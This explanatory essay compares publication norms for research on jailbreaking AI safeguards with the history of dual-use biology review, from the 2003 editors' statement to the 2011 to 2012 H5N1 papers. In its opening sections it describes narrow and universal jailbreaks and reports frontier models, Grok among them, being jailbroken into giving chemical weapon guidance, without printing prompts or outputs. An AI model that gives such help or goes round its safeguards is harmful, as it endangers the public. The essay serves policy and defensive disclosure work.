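# Publication norms for research on bypassing AI safeguards, and what dual-use biology teaches about them

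## What is at stake when a safeguard bypass is published

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Their developers try to stop them from helping with tasks such as making weapons and breaking into computer systems. Researchers inside and outside the companies test those protections and keep finding ways past them. Each time, they must decide what to publish, when, and whom to tell first. Publication norms are the habits and written rules that guide such decisions. Norms for attacks on AI models are only a few years old, and researchers still argue about most of them. Life scientists have had to deal since 2001 with papers whose methods could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and journals, advisory boards and governments have built procedures for handling those papers.

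### Safeguards and jailbreaks

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI model from helping with prohibited tasks. Developers use several at once. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, review past usage for signs of misuse, and limit who can use the strongest versions. They also run classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen a conversation as it happens and block the answer when a request or reply looks dangerous. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes such an arrangement for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. No single layer is perfect, and Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

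A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give help that its safeguards should have blocked. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific task, such as finding one kind of flaw in one kind of program. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of prohibited requests. Anthropic notes in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that the difference matters most when an attack takes several steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak gets help on one step and needs another jailbreak for the next, while a universal jailbreak is more likely to work for every step.

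People disagree about what counts as a bypass. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a jailbreak of it, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real one (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). A different bypass, which Anthropic considered narrow and minor, prompted the US government order that took the model offline within days. But nobody seriously disputes that bypasses exist. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that every system it examined was vulnerable to some form of bypass (UKTN, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspects no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to bypasses.

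Severe cases are not rare either. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, and Adam Gleave, who heads the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, describe tests in which one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. The tests used only combinations of simple, public techniques (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*).

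### How a true and useful finding can do harm

Biologists have faced this problem with dual-use research, which is legitimate research whose results could also be used for harm. *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a briefing for the US Congress, discusses research that aims at scientific understanding and public health but yields results that someone could use to make a biological weapon more effective.

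The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), the expert panel that advises the US government on dual-use biology, conceded that most life-science research arguably has some dual-use potential, and it wanted a higher threshold. In 2007 the NSABB's *Responsible Communication of Life Sciences Research with Dual Use Potential* defined a narrower category, dual-use research of concern (DURC). The term covers research that, on current understanding, one can reasonably expect to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety, agriculture, plants, animals, the environment or materiel. The word "directly" narrows the definition considerably. The board also had in mind threats to populations rather than individuals, and it insisted that the label did not mean the research should not be done or published.

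The term "dual-use research of concern" (DURC) is still common in the biology literature, but US policy no longer uses it as a category. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) instead defines "dangerous gain-of-function" research as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways. This policy replaced the 2024 DURC policy, according to the accompanying notice from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency (2026).

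A more general term is "information hazard," which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Information Hazards* (2011) as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He deliberately excluded false information. Accuracy makes a jailbreak report more dangerous, because a false one mostly wastes a misuser's time. A report that helps defenders can still be hazardous, since fixing a vulnerability takes much the same information as exploiting it.

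Bostrom distinguished several forms that such information can take, three of which matter here. A data hazard is specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea whose details a capable person can work out alone, such as using fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing at information that may already be public. An adversary must search through countless ways to do damage, and a paper that singles out a potent one shortens the search.

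### What defenders and misusers gain

Publication lets other researchers repeat an attack and check whether it works as described. Without publication, outsiders have no good way to settle a dispute like the one between the hacker and Anthropic. The NSABB also gave validation as one of its main reasons for open communication in biology.

Publishing a bypass can also lead to fixes, but this is a weaker reason to publish than it seems. After Amazon researchers found a bypass of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time, though it also raises more false alarms on ordinary programming work. Only Anthropic needed the details to make this fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI also support private reporting, and said that company programmes paying outsiders for reports could help, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports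 Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Publication has the added benefit of alerting other developers, and academics who work on defences, to the weakness.

Publication also puts pressure on developers. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to the company now called SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only response was an automated reply. The prospect of a public paper is one of the few ways an outsider can press a company that doesn't respond. Publication also gives researchers credit. This matters because Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that researchers who feel badly treated may post their findings openly, for attention, in retaliation or to force a quick repair.

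A published bypass gives misusers knowledge, but how much they gain depends on their skill. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, reasoned that the most skilled attackers would have found the technique anyway, and the least skilled cannot apply what they read. Those who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, able to use a discovery but not to make it. For them, a paper replaces weeks of trial and error. This gain is usually called uplift, meaning how far a piece of information or a tool takes a misuser beyond what was already available. Uplift changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model that someone jailbreaks into finding Log4Shell, a famous software flaw of December 2021. The jailbreak would have rated as serious if it had happened before anyone else could find the flaw, but today every scanner detects Log4Shell,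 so the uplift is nil.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask each researcher to choose the rule for publishing that they would want the whole field to follow. They reject researchers' occasional claim that their paper cannot matter because a rival group will soon publish the same thing, since everyone in a field can make that excuse.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Malicious groups are therefore interested in bypasses, though Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not trace either case to a research paper. A case from biology is more closely tied to a publication. Sean Ekins, who runs a drug-discovery company, described in an article how he had used the company's AI model and public data to design molecules resembling known toxins. People who wanted to design chemical weapons then contacted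 him, and he refused to help them. Ekins recounted this at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), and said he would probably not have published had he foreseen it.

Withholding research can also do harm. At the same workshop, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University blamed some of today's ignorance about the H5N1 influenza virus on how hard it has become to study. Bostrom observed that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. Steinn Sigurðsson, representing a large preprint server at the workshop, said that online content "is forever" and that removing a paper draws readers to it, so leaving it up is sometimes safer.

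### Five choices for an author or editor

The NSABB told authors and reviewers that they could decide on content, timing and distribution separately, rather than make a single yes-or-no decision. In practice, this gives authors and editors five main choices, which they can combine. Biologists and their journals still make most of these choices themselves, because the US government, in its 2026 policy, only suggests that journals consider extra review for potentially dangerous gain-of-function papers.

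In a hypothetical case, two academics find a single technique that bypasses the safeguards on three developers' models and gets the models to help with both chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Only two of the developers answer the academics' emails.

If the academics publish in full, the paper goes online immediately with the prompts, code and sample answers. Any laboratory can then check the result, but anyone who wants the chemistry can also get it. That would be hard to defend here, though it would be reasonable if the affected models were no longer in service and their answers contained nothing beyond what a school textbook covers.

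An embargo is an agreed period during which a finding stays private so that developers can make a fix. The academics tell all three companies, name a date 90 days away, and publish on that date. Computer security has long used a similar practice, called coordinated disclosure. The NSABB wanted any delay to have a clearly defined endpoint. Without one, the third developer could hold up the paper forever by not answering an email. Flaws that transfer between models make disclosure before a fix riskier, and it is hard even to list everyone who should be told, because companies build general-purpose models into products without always saying so, as Stanford CRFM noted in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025).

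Redaction means publishing the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. A redacted paper on a safeguard bypass would give the success rates and outline the weakness, but omit the prompts, the code and the model's answers. Other scientists then have to take the result largely on trust, which was one of the complaints in the dispute over the H5N1 bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012.

Restricted access, in which a redacted paper is published and applicants who pass a check can read the rest, recovers some of that loss. But someone has to keep running the checks. For biological AI tools, NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) divides this work into assigning risk levels to the tools, defining who counts as a legitimate user, and verifying that applicants are who they claim to be. Gronvall called sharing only with legitimate users ideal but extremely difficult.

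The last option is to withhold the paper and tell only the developers, or nobody. This slows the technique's spread unless someone else finds it. But any other developer with the same weakness never hears of it, and outsiders cannot tell whether those who were told fixed anything. The NSABB wanted restrictions on communication to be rare exceptions, and withholding a paper is the most severe restriction.

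### The four layers of a jailbreak paper

These choices become easier when an author decides what to publish part by part. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that AI researchers can release basic insights, detailed results, code and easy-to-use tools separately, and that each helps different people. A jailbreak paper has four layers, which fit Bostrom's categories fairly well.

| Layer | In the invented case | Main hazard | Once developers have fixed the flaw |
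| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fact that a bypass exists | One technique beats three developers' safeguards | Attention | Little danger remains |
| The general method | An outline of why the safeguards miss it | Idea | Variants may still work |
| The code or exact prompts | Files that run the attack | Data | They fail on repaired models but may work on others |
| The harmful outputs obtained | The models' answers about chemical weapons | Data | Unchanged |

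The danger of publishing a jailbreak's harmful outputs is easy to overlook. A fix can make a prompt useless, but working instructions for a weapon stay dangerous even after the model that produced them is fixed. The outputs also do the least for defence. A developer or an expert assessor may need to see them to judge how serious the jailbreak is, but hardly anyone else does. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep both full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work at a high level after a fix or an agreed period. There is a good case for going further and treating the two differently, so that prompts could be released once they have stopped working everywhere, while only vetted readers could see the outputs.

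Even the information in the top row carries some risk. Bostrom noted that merely showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. But this is the information that users and policymakers most need, and it gives a misuser the least help.

At least one team already restricts access to the full version of its work. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares safeguards across frontier models, appeared in a redacted version that focuses on overall results. The team first sent the full text to the frontier companies to get corrections and help them improve their security. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request the full text by submitting their name, organisation and intended use through a form.

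It is uncertain how long such divisions will hold. A paper without code is harder for unskilled attackers and defenders to use, but Shevlane and Dafoe expected that it would often trigger further work that lowers the barrier. AI may now be speeding up that work. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software largely on their own, could help people build harmful biological AI tools or modify existing ones. AISI took this possibility seriously enough to test whether leading agents could recreate published biological tools from limited information. If an agent can turn a paragraph describing a method into a working attack, withholding the code but publishing the paragraph gives much less protection than it seems to.

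## Biology journals begin to screen papers, 2001 to 2010

Biology journals have the longest record of assessing papers for misuse risk before publication. This prepublication review can change what is published, when, or to whom. A group of leading journals committed to it in 2003, though no law required it. Over the next few years they screened tens of thousands of manuscripts and stopped almost none. People who study the subject still disagree about how to interpret that result.

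### Mousepox, the anthrax letters and synthetic polio

In February 2001 the *Journal of Virology* published an experiment by Australian scientists who were trying to turn mousepox into a contraceptive for wild rodents. Their altered virus turned out to be far deadlier than the natural one, killing vaccinated mice and mice with inherited resistance. According to Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the worry was that the same technique could make other pox viruses, including smallpox, more lethal. Critics objected mainly to the publication of the method. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) recounts that some thought such papers could serve terrorists as a "roadmap".

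George Poste, a former head of research at the drug company SmithKline Beecham, chaired a US Defense Department task force on bioterrorism. He wanted procedures for vetting, classifying or otherwise restricting biologists' research and publications. The policy analyst Gerald Epstein proposed a category of "contentious research" for basic work with immediate weapons implications. Both warned that if scientists did not start discussing controls themselves, others might impose much harsher ones.

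In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, someone mailed anthrax spores to members of Congress and news organisations. No research paper was at issue, and the first laws that Congress passed in response tightened control over who could keep, move and use dangerous germs. But the Homeland Security Act of 2002 required government agencies to safeguard information that was "sensitive but unclassified", and scientists feared that officials would apply the phrase to basic research.

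In 2002 Eckard Wimmer and colleagues at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made poliovirus chemically from its known genetic sequence. Critics saw this as a sign that someone could build a pathogen from sequence information alone. Their concern was harder to address than the one about mousepox, because cutting the laboratory procedure from the paper would have left the idea in print and the sequences in public databases. In a later study of genome databases, the National Research Council doubted that anyone could identify which sequences posed a significant security risk.

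### The editors' statement of 2003

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM), which publishes many of the field's journals, urged the US National Academy of Sciences to bring publishers, scientists and security experts together. They met in Washington on January 9, 2003. The next day a group made up mostly of editors met separately, and on February 15 it released the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*.

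The 32 signatories were a mixed group, although news reports described them all as journal editors. They included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), two government officials, the head of the American Library Association's intellectual freedom office, and Poste. Wimmer signed too, as did Ariella Rosengard, whose 2002 comparison of smallpox with its vaccine had also alarmed critics.

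The signatories agreed that some information is too useful to terrorists to publish, and admitted that they could not define it. They then set out four points:

- Journals must publish good research "in sufficient detail to permit reproducibility", because neither medicine nor biodefence can build on results that nobody has checked.
- Editors and authors would deal responsibly with the security questions that a paper raised, and get better at noticing them.
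- Journals should design a review process for such papers, and could copy the procedures that some of them already had.
- If an editor concluded that the potential harm outweighed the potential benefit, the authors should modify the paper or the journal should not publish it.

The signatories promised both to publish reproducible detail and to modify dangerous papers, and these promises are in tension. They protected replication by making full detail the default and modification the exception. They did not explain what an editor could cut from a methods section while leaving the experiment repeatable, and there may be no general answer, since a misuser often needs the same details as an honest laboratory. Eight years later, editors still had not found one. At a meeting that the NSABB (2011) convened that January, they agreed that methods sections should stay complete enough for others to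 repeat the work. This rules out most redaction and leaves an editor with a worrying paper little choice but to add context or reject it.

The signatories also had political reasons to act. Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw the statement as an attempt to prevent heavy-handed US regulation. Parney Albright, an official at the new Department of Homeland Security, was openly telling scientists that year to devise a process before the public demanded that the government do it for them.

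### The Fink report and the founding of the NSABB

The signatories thought that no list could yet capture the dangerous information. Later in 2003 one of them, the geneticist Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired a National Research Council committee that drew up a list anyway. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, came out in book form in 2004, and most people call it the Fink report. The committee listed experiments rather than facts. It wanted someone to take a second look at any project that would:

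- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a germ resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs
- make a germ more harmful, or a harmless one harmful
- help a germ spread more easily
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help turn a germ or toxin into a weapon.

The mousepox experiment fits at least two of these descriptions. The committee wanted research institutions' existing biosafety and genetic-engineering committees to review such projects before they began, but it did not propose banning them. It argued that journals can provide only an extra layer of protection, because authors have usually described their work to colleagues and at conferences by the time they submit a manuscript. It also insisted that any review of publications rely on voluntary self-governance by scientists rather than government regulation.

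The committee also called for a national advisory board, and the US government created the NSABB in March 2004. The board took more than a year to start work. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) swore in 23 members in June 2005. Their expertise included molecular biology, infectious disease, veterinary medicine, national security, law enforcement and scientific publishing. Federal agencies sent non-voting members.

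The board could only advise, and the officials it advised had very little power to stop a paper. A 1985 presidential directive, NSDD-189, allows open publication of basic research unless the government classifies it. Donald Kennedy, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, relied on this directive when he wrote in October 2005 that officials could advise a journal but could not order it to drop a paper on the grounds that they considered its findings "sensitive".

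It was unclear whether the board was supposed to judge individual papers. Scientific American describes such reviews as outside the board's official remit, but the mandate quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) included "case-specific advice" on how scientists communicate sensitive research. Kennedy thought the board should develop principles and leave decisions about particular papers to others.

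### Two papers in 2005

PNAS faced its first serious test before the board had met. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modelled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin into the US milk supply. The journal gave the manuscript the special security review it had promised in 2003, accepted it, and sent proofs to reporters under embargo. It planned to publish on May 25, 2005. Stewart Simonson, the US health department's assistant secretary for public health emergency preparedness, wrote to object, and PNAS postponed publication.

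The journal and its publisher, the National Academy of Sciences, met government representatives to hear their specific concerns. The Academy's governing council then decided to publish the article as accepted. It appeared online in late June with a commentary by the Academy's president, Bruce Alberts. Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* that the month's delay produced no substantive changes.

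Alberts argued that a terrorist could already find everything important in the article on the internet, and that open analysis of terrorism can make a country safer. Wein hoped the paper would put pressure on policymakers, because he saw no sign that the food industry or the government was taking deliberate attacks seriously enough. The health department was unconvinced, and its spokesman told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that the way the authors had packaged the information could have consequences. This is a good objection, and Alberts's point about the internet does not really answer it. An author who gathers scattered public facts and applies them to a target can create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

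Elisa Harris, a security scholar at the University of Maryland, told Check that the dispute showed the 2003 statement was not enough, and that editors needed real guidelines for assessing a manuscript. Alberts suggested that the NSABB use the paper as a case study.

Two papers on the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed an estimated 50 million people, reached the board that autumn. The one for *Nature* described the last of the virus's genes, and the one for *Science* described rebuilding the virus and testing it in mice. During peer review, someone recognised that people might question whether the reconstruction should be published, so the authors consulted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and two parts of the NIH. The heads of all three offices thought the benefits far outweighed the risks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use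 Biological Research*.

At the last minute, the US health secretary, Michael Leavitt, insisted that the NSABB examine the work as well. The board received both papers in September 2005 and unanimously endorsed publication. It asked the authors to say more about the benefits to public health, and asked for a communication plan that included an editorial. It also wanted the government to look at how laboratories contain the 1918 virus. The papers appeared in early October. *Science* ran the editorial but, according to the National Academies, published the reconstruction paper without the text changes the board had recommended.

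Two senior officials, Fauci and Gerberding (2005), defended the decision in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus* on the day the papers were announced. They wrote that the techniques were not new and that anyone with the will and the means could already use them. The H5N1 bird flu then spreading in Asia had acquired five of the ten genetic changes that the researchers associated with human-to-human spread in 1918, so people tracking H5N1 could use the results immediately.

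The review was a poor test of the board. The members had little time to deliberate, and Keim later regretted that they had not taken longer, because their decision influenced later policy. Their decision also mattered less than it seemed, since Kennedy maintained that *Science* could and would have published the paper regardless of their conclusion.

### What the screening caught

The NSABB reviewed only one more manuscript before 2011, a comparison of smallpox genomes that arrived in November 2005. The board recommended publication with added context on safety measures and public health benefits. In all three early cases, it asked authors to add material but not to remove any. Editors at the January 2011 meeting pointed out that a commentary can explain a paper responsibly but can also draw attention to work that few people would otherwise have noticed.

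Journals did the rest of the screening themselves, using different methods. ASM added a checkbox to its referees' forms that alerted the editor when ticked, according to the magazine Science Editor. An NSABB working group (2010) found that *Science* expected authors and reviewers to flag concerns, while journals with "Nature" in their titles relied on their editors, who consulted experts when needed. Other journals from the publisher of *Science* did not follow its policy.

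Rappert collected the counts for ASM's and Nature's journals, which are the best available for this period.

| Who screened | Manuscripts | Flagged | Changed | Rejected over misuse risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASM journals, a sample from after the 2003 statement | 16,000 | 3 | None redacted | None |
| Nature Publishing Group, biology submissions, 2005 to 2008 | 74,000 | 28 | No figure | None |

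ASM's editors thus sent about one manuscript in 5,300 for extra review, and Nature's editors flagged about one in 2,600. The zeros for ASM come from a later account, the *Biorisk Management Case Study*, which reports that ASM's journals have never rejected or redacted a manuscript over dual-use concerns.

Harris (2016) told a National Academies committee of two known cases since the NSABB's creation in which editors rejected a manuscript because they could not agree with the authors about removing sensitive information. One manuscript described how smallpox could evade diagnostic tests, and its author published it elsewhere. The other modelled anthrax attacks. Rappert concluded in 2014 that no formal civilian review since 2003 seemed to have found that a paper's risks outweighed its benefits, but Harris was drawing on an article published in 2015. These counts also leave out changes negotiated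 privately. Editors have persuaded authors to remove or modify details "on several occasions", according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, but nobody has published a total.

Most journals had no procedure for handling dual-use papers. David Resnik and colleagues at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences wrote to a random sample of 400 life-science journals, and 155 replied. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that 7.7% of those had a written policy on dual-use papers and 5.8% had reviewed such a paper in the previous five years. One editor had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term. Another seemed to think that a dual-use policy meant running two kinds of peer review. The true share with a policy may be lower if editors who had never considered the question were less likely to reply.

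A 2011 survey that Harris cites reached 127 editors, who together served about 292 journals. Only 11 editors had any experience of biosecurity review. Nearly three quarters agreed that they were responsible for considering biosecurity when reviewing manuscripts, and about a third accepted that national security might require some form of censorship. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one.

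### Low risk, weak detection or self-censorship

Very few biology papers are dangerous, which probably explains much of the low counts. ASM told the National Academies in 2017 that 0.04% of the manuscripts submitted to its journals each year mentioned one of the agents covered by US policy on dual-use research of concern. But that figure depends on a list of germs, and a dangerous technique can appear in work on a germ that was never listed, such as mousepox. At the 2011 meeting, editors described a government list of dangerous agents as insufficient for flagging papers.

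The growth in biodefence funding is another reason to doubt that the risk was simply low. After 2001 the US government put billions of dollars into biodefence research, much of it in civilian laboratories. Rappert points out that this was the kind of work most likely to raise concerns. If screening had been sensitive, the extra research should have produced a noticeable number of flagged papers, but people kept citing the same few experiments. The Australian mousepox team said they had done further work after 2001 that also showed how to make viruses deadlier, and it attracted little notice.

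Poor detection of risky papers explains this better. Between 2004 and 2008 British researchers held seminars with about 3,000 life scientists on several continents, and found very few who had thought about how someone might misuse their research. A referee who has never considered the question is unlikely to flag a paper. Harris adds that everyone involved has a reason to let a paper through. Authors need publications, institutional reviewers may not want to make trouble for a colleague who could later review them, and editors dislike restrictions on principle. The NSABB itself depended on the NIH for money and staff, and the NIH sponsored much of the research in question.

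The Nature journals rejected none of the 28 papers they flagged, which poor detection cannot explain. Rappert argues that reviewers took the benefits of research for granted and expected anyone who alleged a risk to prove it. Risk is hard to prove because a reviewer would have to estimate what unknown people might do with a result at some unspecified time. Most papers also add only a little to earlier ones, so an author can nearly always say that the dangerous part was already in print. All 28 papers may have deserved publication, but journals that reviewed papers this way would probably have published them even if they hadn't.

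Some risky work may never have reached an editor. In a 2007 survey, published in 2009, the National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) questioned AAAS members interested in the life sciences. Nearly one in six respondents had changed their own research because they worried that bioterrorists might use it. Some decided against a project, and others changed whom they worked with or how they communicated their results. Only 16% of the people approached completed the survey, and worried people were probably more likely to respond.

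Even if every scientist who did not complete the survey had changed nothing, about 2.5% of those approached would still have altered their work. That is more than 60 times the proportion of papers that Nature's editors flagged, although a share of scientists is not directly comparable with a share of manuscripts, and many of the changes may have been small or needless. Scientists apparently made far more of these decisions in private than journals made through formal review, and nobody checked whether they held back the right things.

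The published figures cannot show how much each explanation contributes, because nobody collected data across journals on papers that editors rejected or changed over misuse risk. The NSABB's working group also found that no journal had a policy for a manuscript that raised dual-use concerns but was rejected on scientific grounds. Such a paper went back to its authors, who could submit it to another journal or post it online. An independent panel could have directly measured how well screening detected misuse risk by rereading a random sample of papers that had passed. The board first advised journals to withhold details in November 2011, when it reviewed two papers on bird flu.

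## The bird flu papers and the failure of redaction, 2011 to 2012

The two bird flu papers were the first serious test of redaction in the life sciences. In late 2011 the NSABB advised *Nature* and *Science* to publish the findings but not the methods. By the end of March 2012 the board had dropped that advice, and by the end of June both journals had published the papers in full. This was partly because the papers had come to look less dangerous, but probably more because nobody could find a way to get the missing details to the people who needed them.

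### What the two groups found

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that began infecting people in 1997. It spreads easily among birds but rarely infects people. By early 2012 it had killed about 59% of the people known to have caught it, nearly all of whom had been in close contact with infected poultry. Virologists did not know whether it could ever spread through the air between mammals, and some respected ones thought it could not.

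Two groups with NIH funding set out to learn whether H5N1 bird flu could start spreading between people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Using different methods, each group separately produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Kawaoka's virus, a hybrid of H5N1 and a human strain, did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's group found that five genetic changes were enough for the virus to spread this way. Scientists had already seen each change in wild H5N1 viruses, though not all five together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a briefing for the US Congress.

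Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before any journal had accepted it. He said that someone had persuaded him to do something "really, really stupid". *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the product "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Newspapers repeated this widely. He sent his paper to *Science* in the United States, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature* in Britain. An NSABB press statement (2012) dates both submissions to October.

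### The advice to publish the conclusions only

The US government asked the NSABB to review both manuscripts, and the health department announced the board's unanimous advice on December 20, 2011. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit "the methodological and other details" that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to add a fuller explanation of the public health benefits and of the precautions that had protected laboratory workers and the public.

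Board members gave their reasons in a *Science* article of January 31, 2012, which the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints. They judged the possible harm "of unusually high magnitude", because a virus that spread between people and kept its lethality could cause a worse pandemic than the one in 1918. They feared that the details would help "some person, organization, or government" to make such a virus on purpose. They also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the work, but *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes this as a secondary concern at that stage.

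The members believed that removing the methods from a paper would remove most of the danger and keep most of the benefit, because governments could prepare for a pandemic once warned that H5N1 could cause one. The argument is sound if health officials can act on the warning alone. Flu experts soon replied that officials could not, because people who track the virus in the field would want to know which mutations to look for.

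Although the advice was not binding, both journals held the papers back. The researchers complied under protest, according to a letter from the Dutch health minister in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), the bird flu file of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house. The redacted papers were due in March 2012, and *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* notes that certain authorised researchers were to have access to the full details. The US government said it was working on a secure way to give them that access, so the advice depended on a distribution system that did not yet exist.

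### The moratorium and the Geneva meeting

On January 20, 2012, about 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would suspend some of their work for 60 days. They stopped experiments that could make highly pathogenic bird flu more transmissible in mammals, and experiments with the H5N1 viruses that already spread between ferrets. The US agencies that fund or conduct such research said they would observe the pause too. Other work on H5N1 continued.

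The board had discussed a moratorium on broadly communicating such results until scientists had agreed on rules. The researchers' moratorium instead stopped new experiments and did not cover the two finished papers. It lasted until January 2013, much longer than 60 days, and by then both papers had been in print for months.

The World Health Organization (WHO) had reason to worry that redaction could undermine the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which its member states had adopted in May 2011 after years of difficult negotiation. Under the framework, countries where dangerous flu viruses circulate share samples, and the countries and organisations that receive them share the resulting benefits. A country that had supplied viruses might feel cheated and stop sending samples if the United States decided who could read the results.

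The WHO held a meeting in Geneva on February 16 and 17 at the request of the Dutch and US governments. The 22 participants read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security and heard from the authors. They agreed that full disclosure was preferable "from a public health perspective" and that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers because health officials needed the information urgently. Before publication, they wanted a plan to explain the studies to the public and a review of the safety and security questions the new knowledge raised.

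This group was unlikely to favour secrecy. It consisted largely of flu and public health experts, some of them directly involved in the work, and the WHO had told the group to find a practical solution rather than debate the wider issues. But its members had read the papers and knew how flu surveillance works, so their judgement that a redacted version would serve surveillance badly deserves weight.

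### The second review

On February 29, Anthony Fauci, whose institute at the NIH had funded the research, announced that the government would ask the NSABB to reconsider, Waters reported in *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*. At an open meeting that month, Fouchier said his virus was less transmissible and less pathogenic than the first press reports had suggested, according to MDedge. In his revised paper, he made clear that the ferrets infected through the air had not died and wrote more about the benefits to public health, because *Science* had given him extra space.

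The board met in private on March 29 and 30. Members read the revised manuscripts, questioned the authors, saw unpublished data on how the virus was evolving in the field, and heard a classified security briefing. They then voted on each paper separately.

| | Kawaoka's paper, *Nature* | Fouchier's paper, *Science* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First advice, announced December 20, 2011 | Publish conclusions, omit methods and details (unanimous) | Publish conclusions, omit methods and details (unanimous) |
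| Second advice, March 30, 2012 | Publish in full (unanimous) | Publish data, methods and conclusions after scientific clarifications (12 to 6) |
| Publication in full | Online May 2, 2012 | June 2012 |

The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives both sides' reasons. The majority thought the revised papers were not "immediately enabling", meaning that nobody could soon use them to cause harm. As the majority read the data, neither research group had described a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. To the six dissenters, Fouchier's modified viruses appeared as pathogenic as the H5N1 strain he had started from. Kawaoka's paper troubled them less because he had worked with milder strains.

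The disagreement was partly about facts that the experiments could not settle. The Geneva participants had noted that both studies tested only whether airborne spread was possible. Neither group had designed its work to measure how deadly the new viruses were or how well they spread.

The board also changed its test. In the first review it asked whether the harm from publication exceeded the benefits. In March it said it supported unrestricted communication unless someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant risk in the near term, or the risk was so grave that no benefit could justify it. A paper that might help a skilled group several years later could fail the first test but pass the near-term part of the second. The majority still required another review of the paper if Fouchier added information that would let someone build a virus both highly pathogenic and airborne.

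NIH director Francis Collins and the US health secretary accepted the new advice on April 20. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper less than two weeks later, but Fouchier also needed the Dutch government's permission.

### A dissenting member and the official reply

In a leaked letter to the NIH dated April 12, Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota and one of the six dissenters, wrote that officials had designed the meeting "to produce the outcome that occurred". He said he was not suggesting a sinister motive, but thought that officials cared more about getting the government out of a difficult position than about carefully weighing risks and benefits. CIDRAP News, published by the research centre Osterholm directed, covered the dispute in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012).

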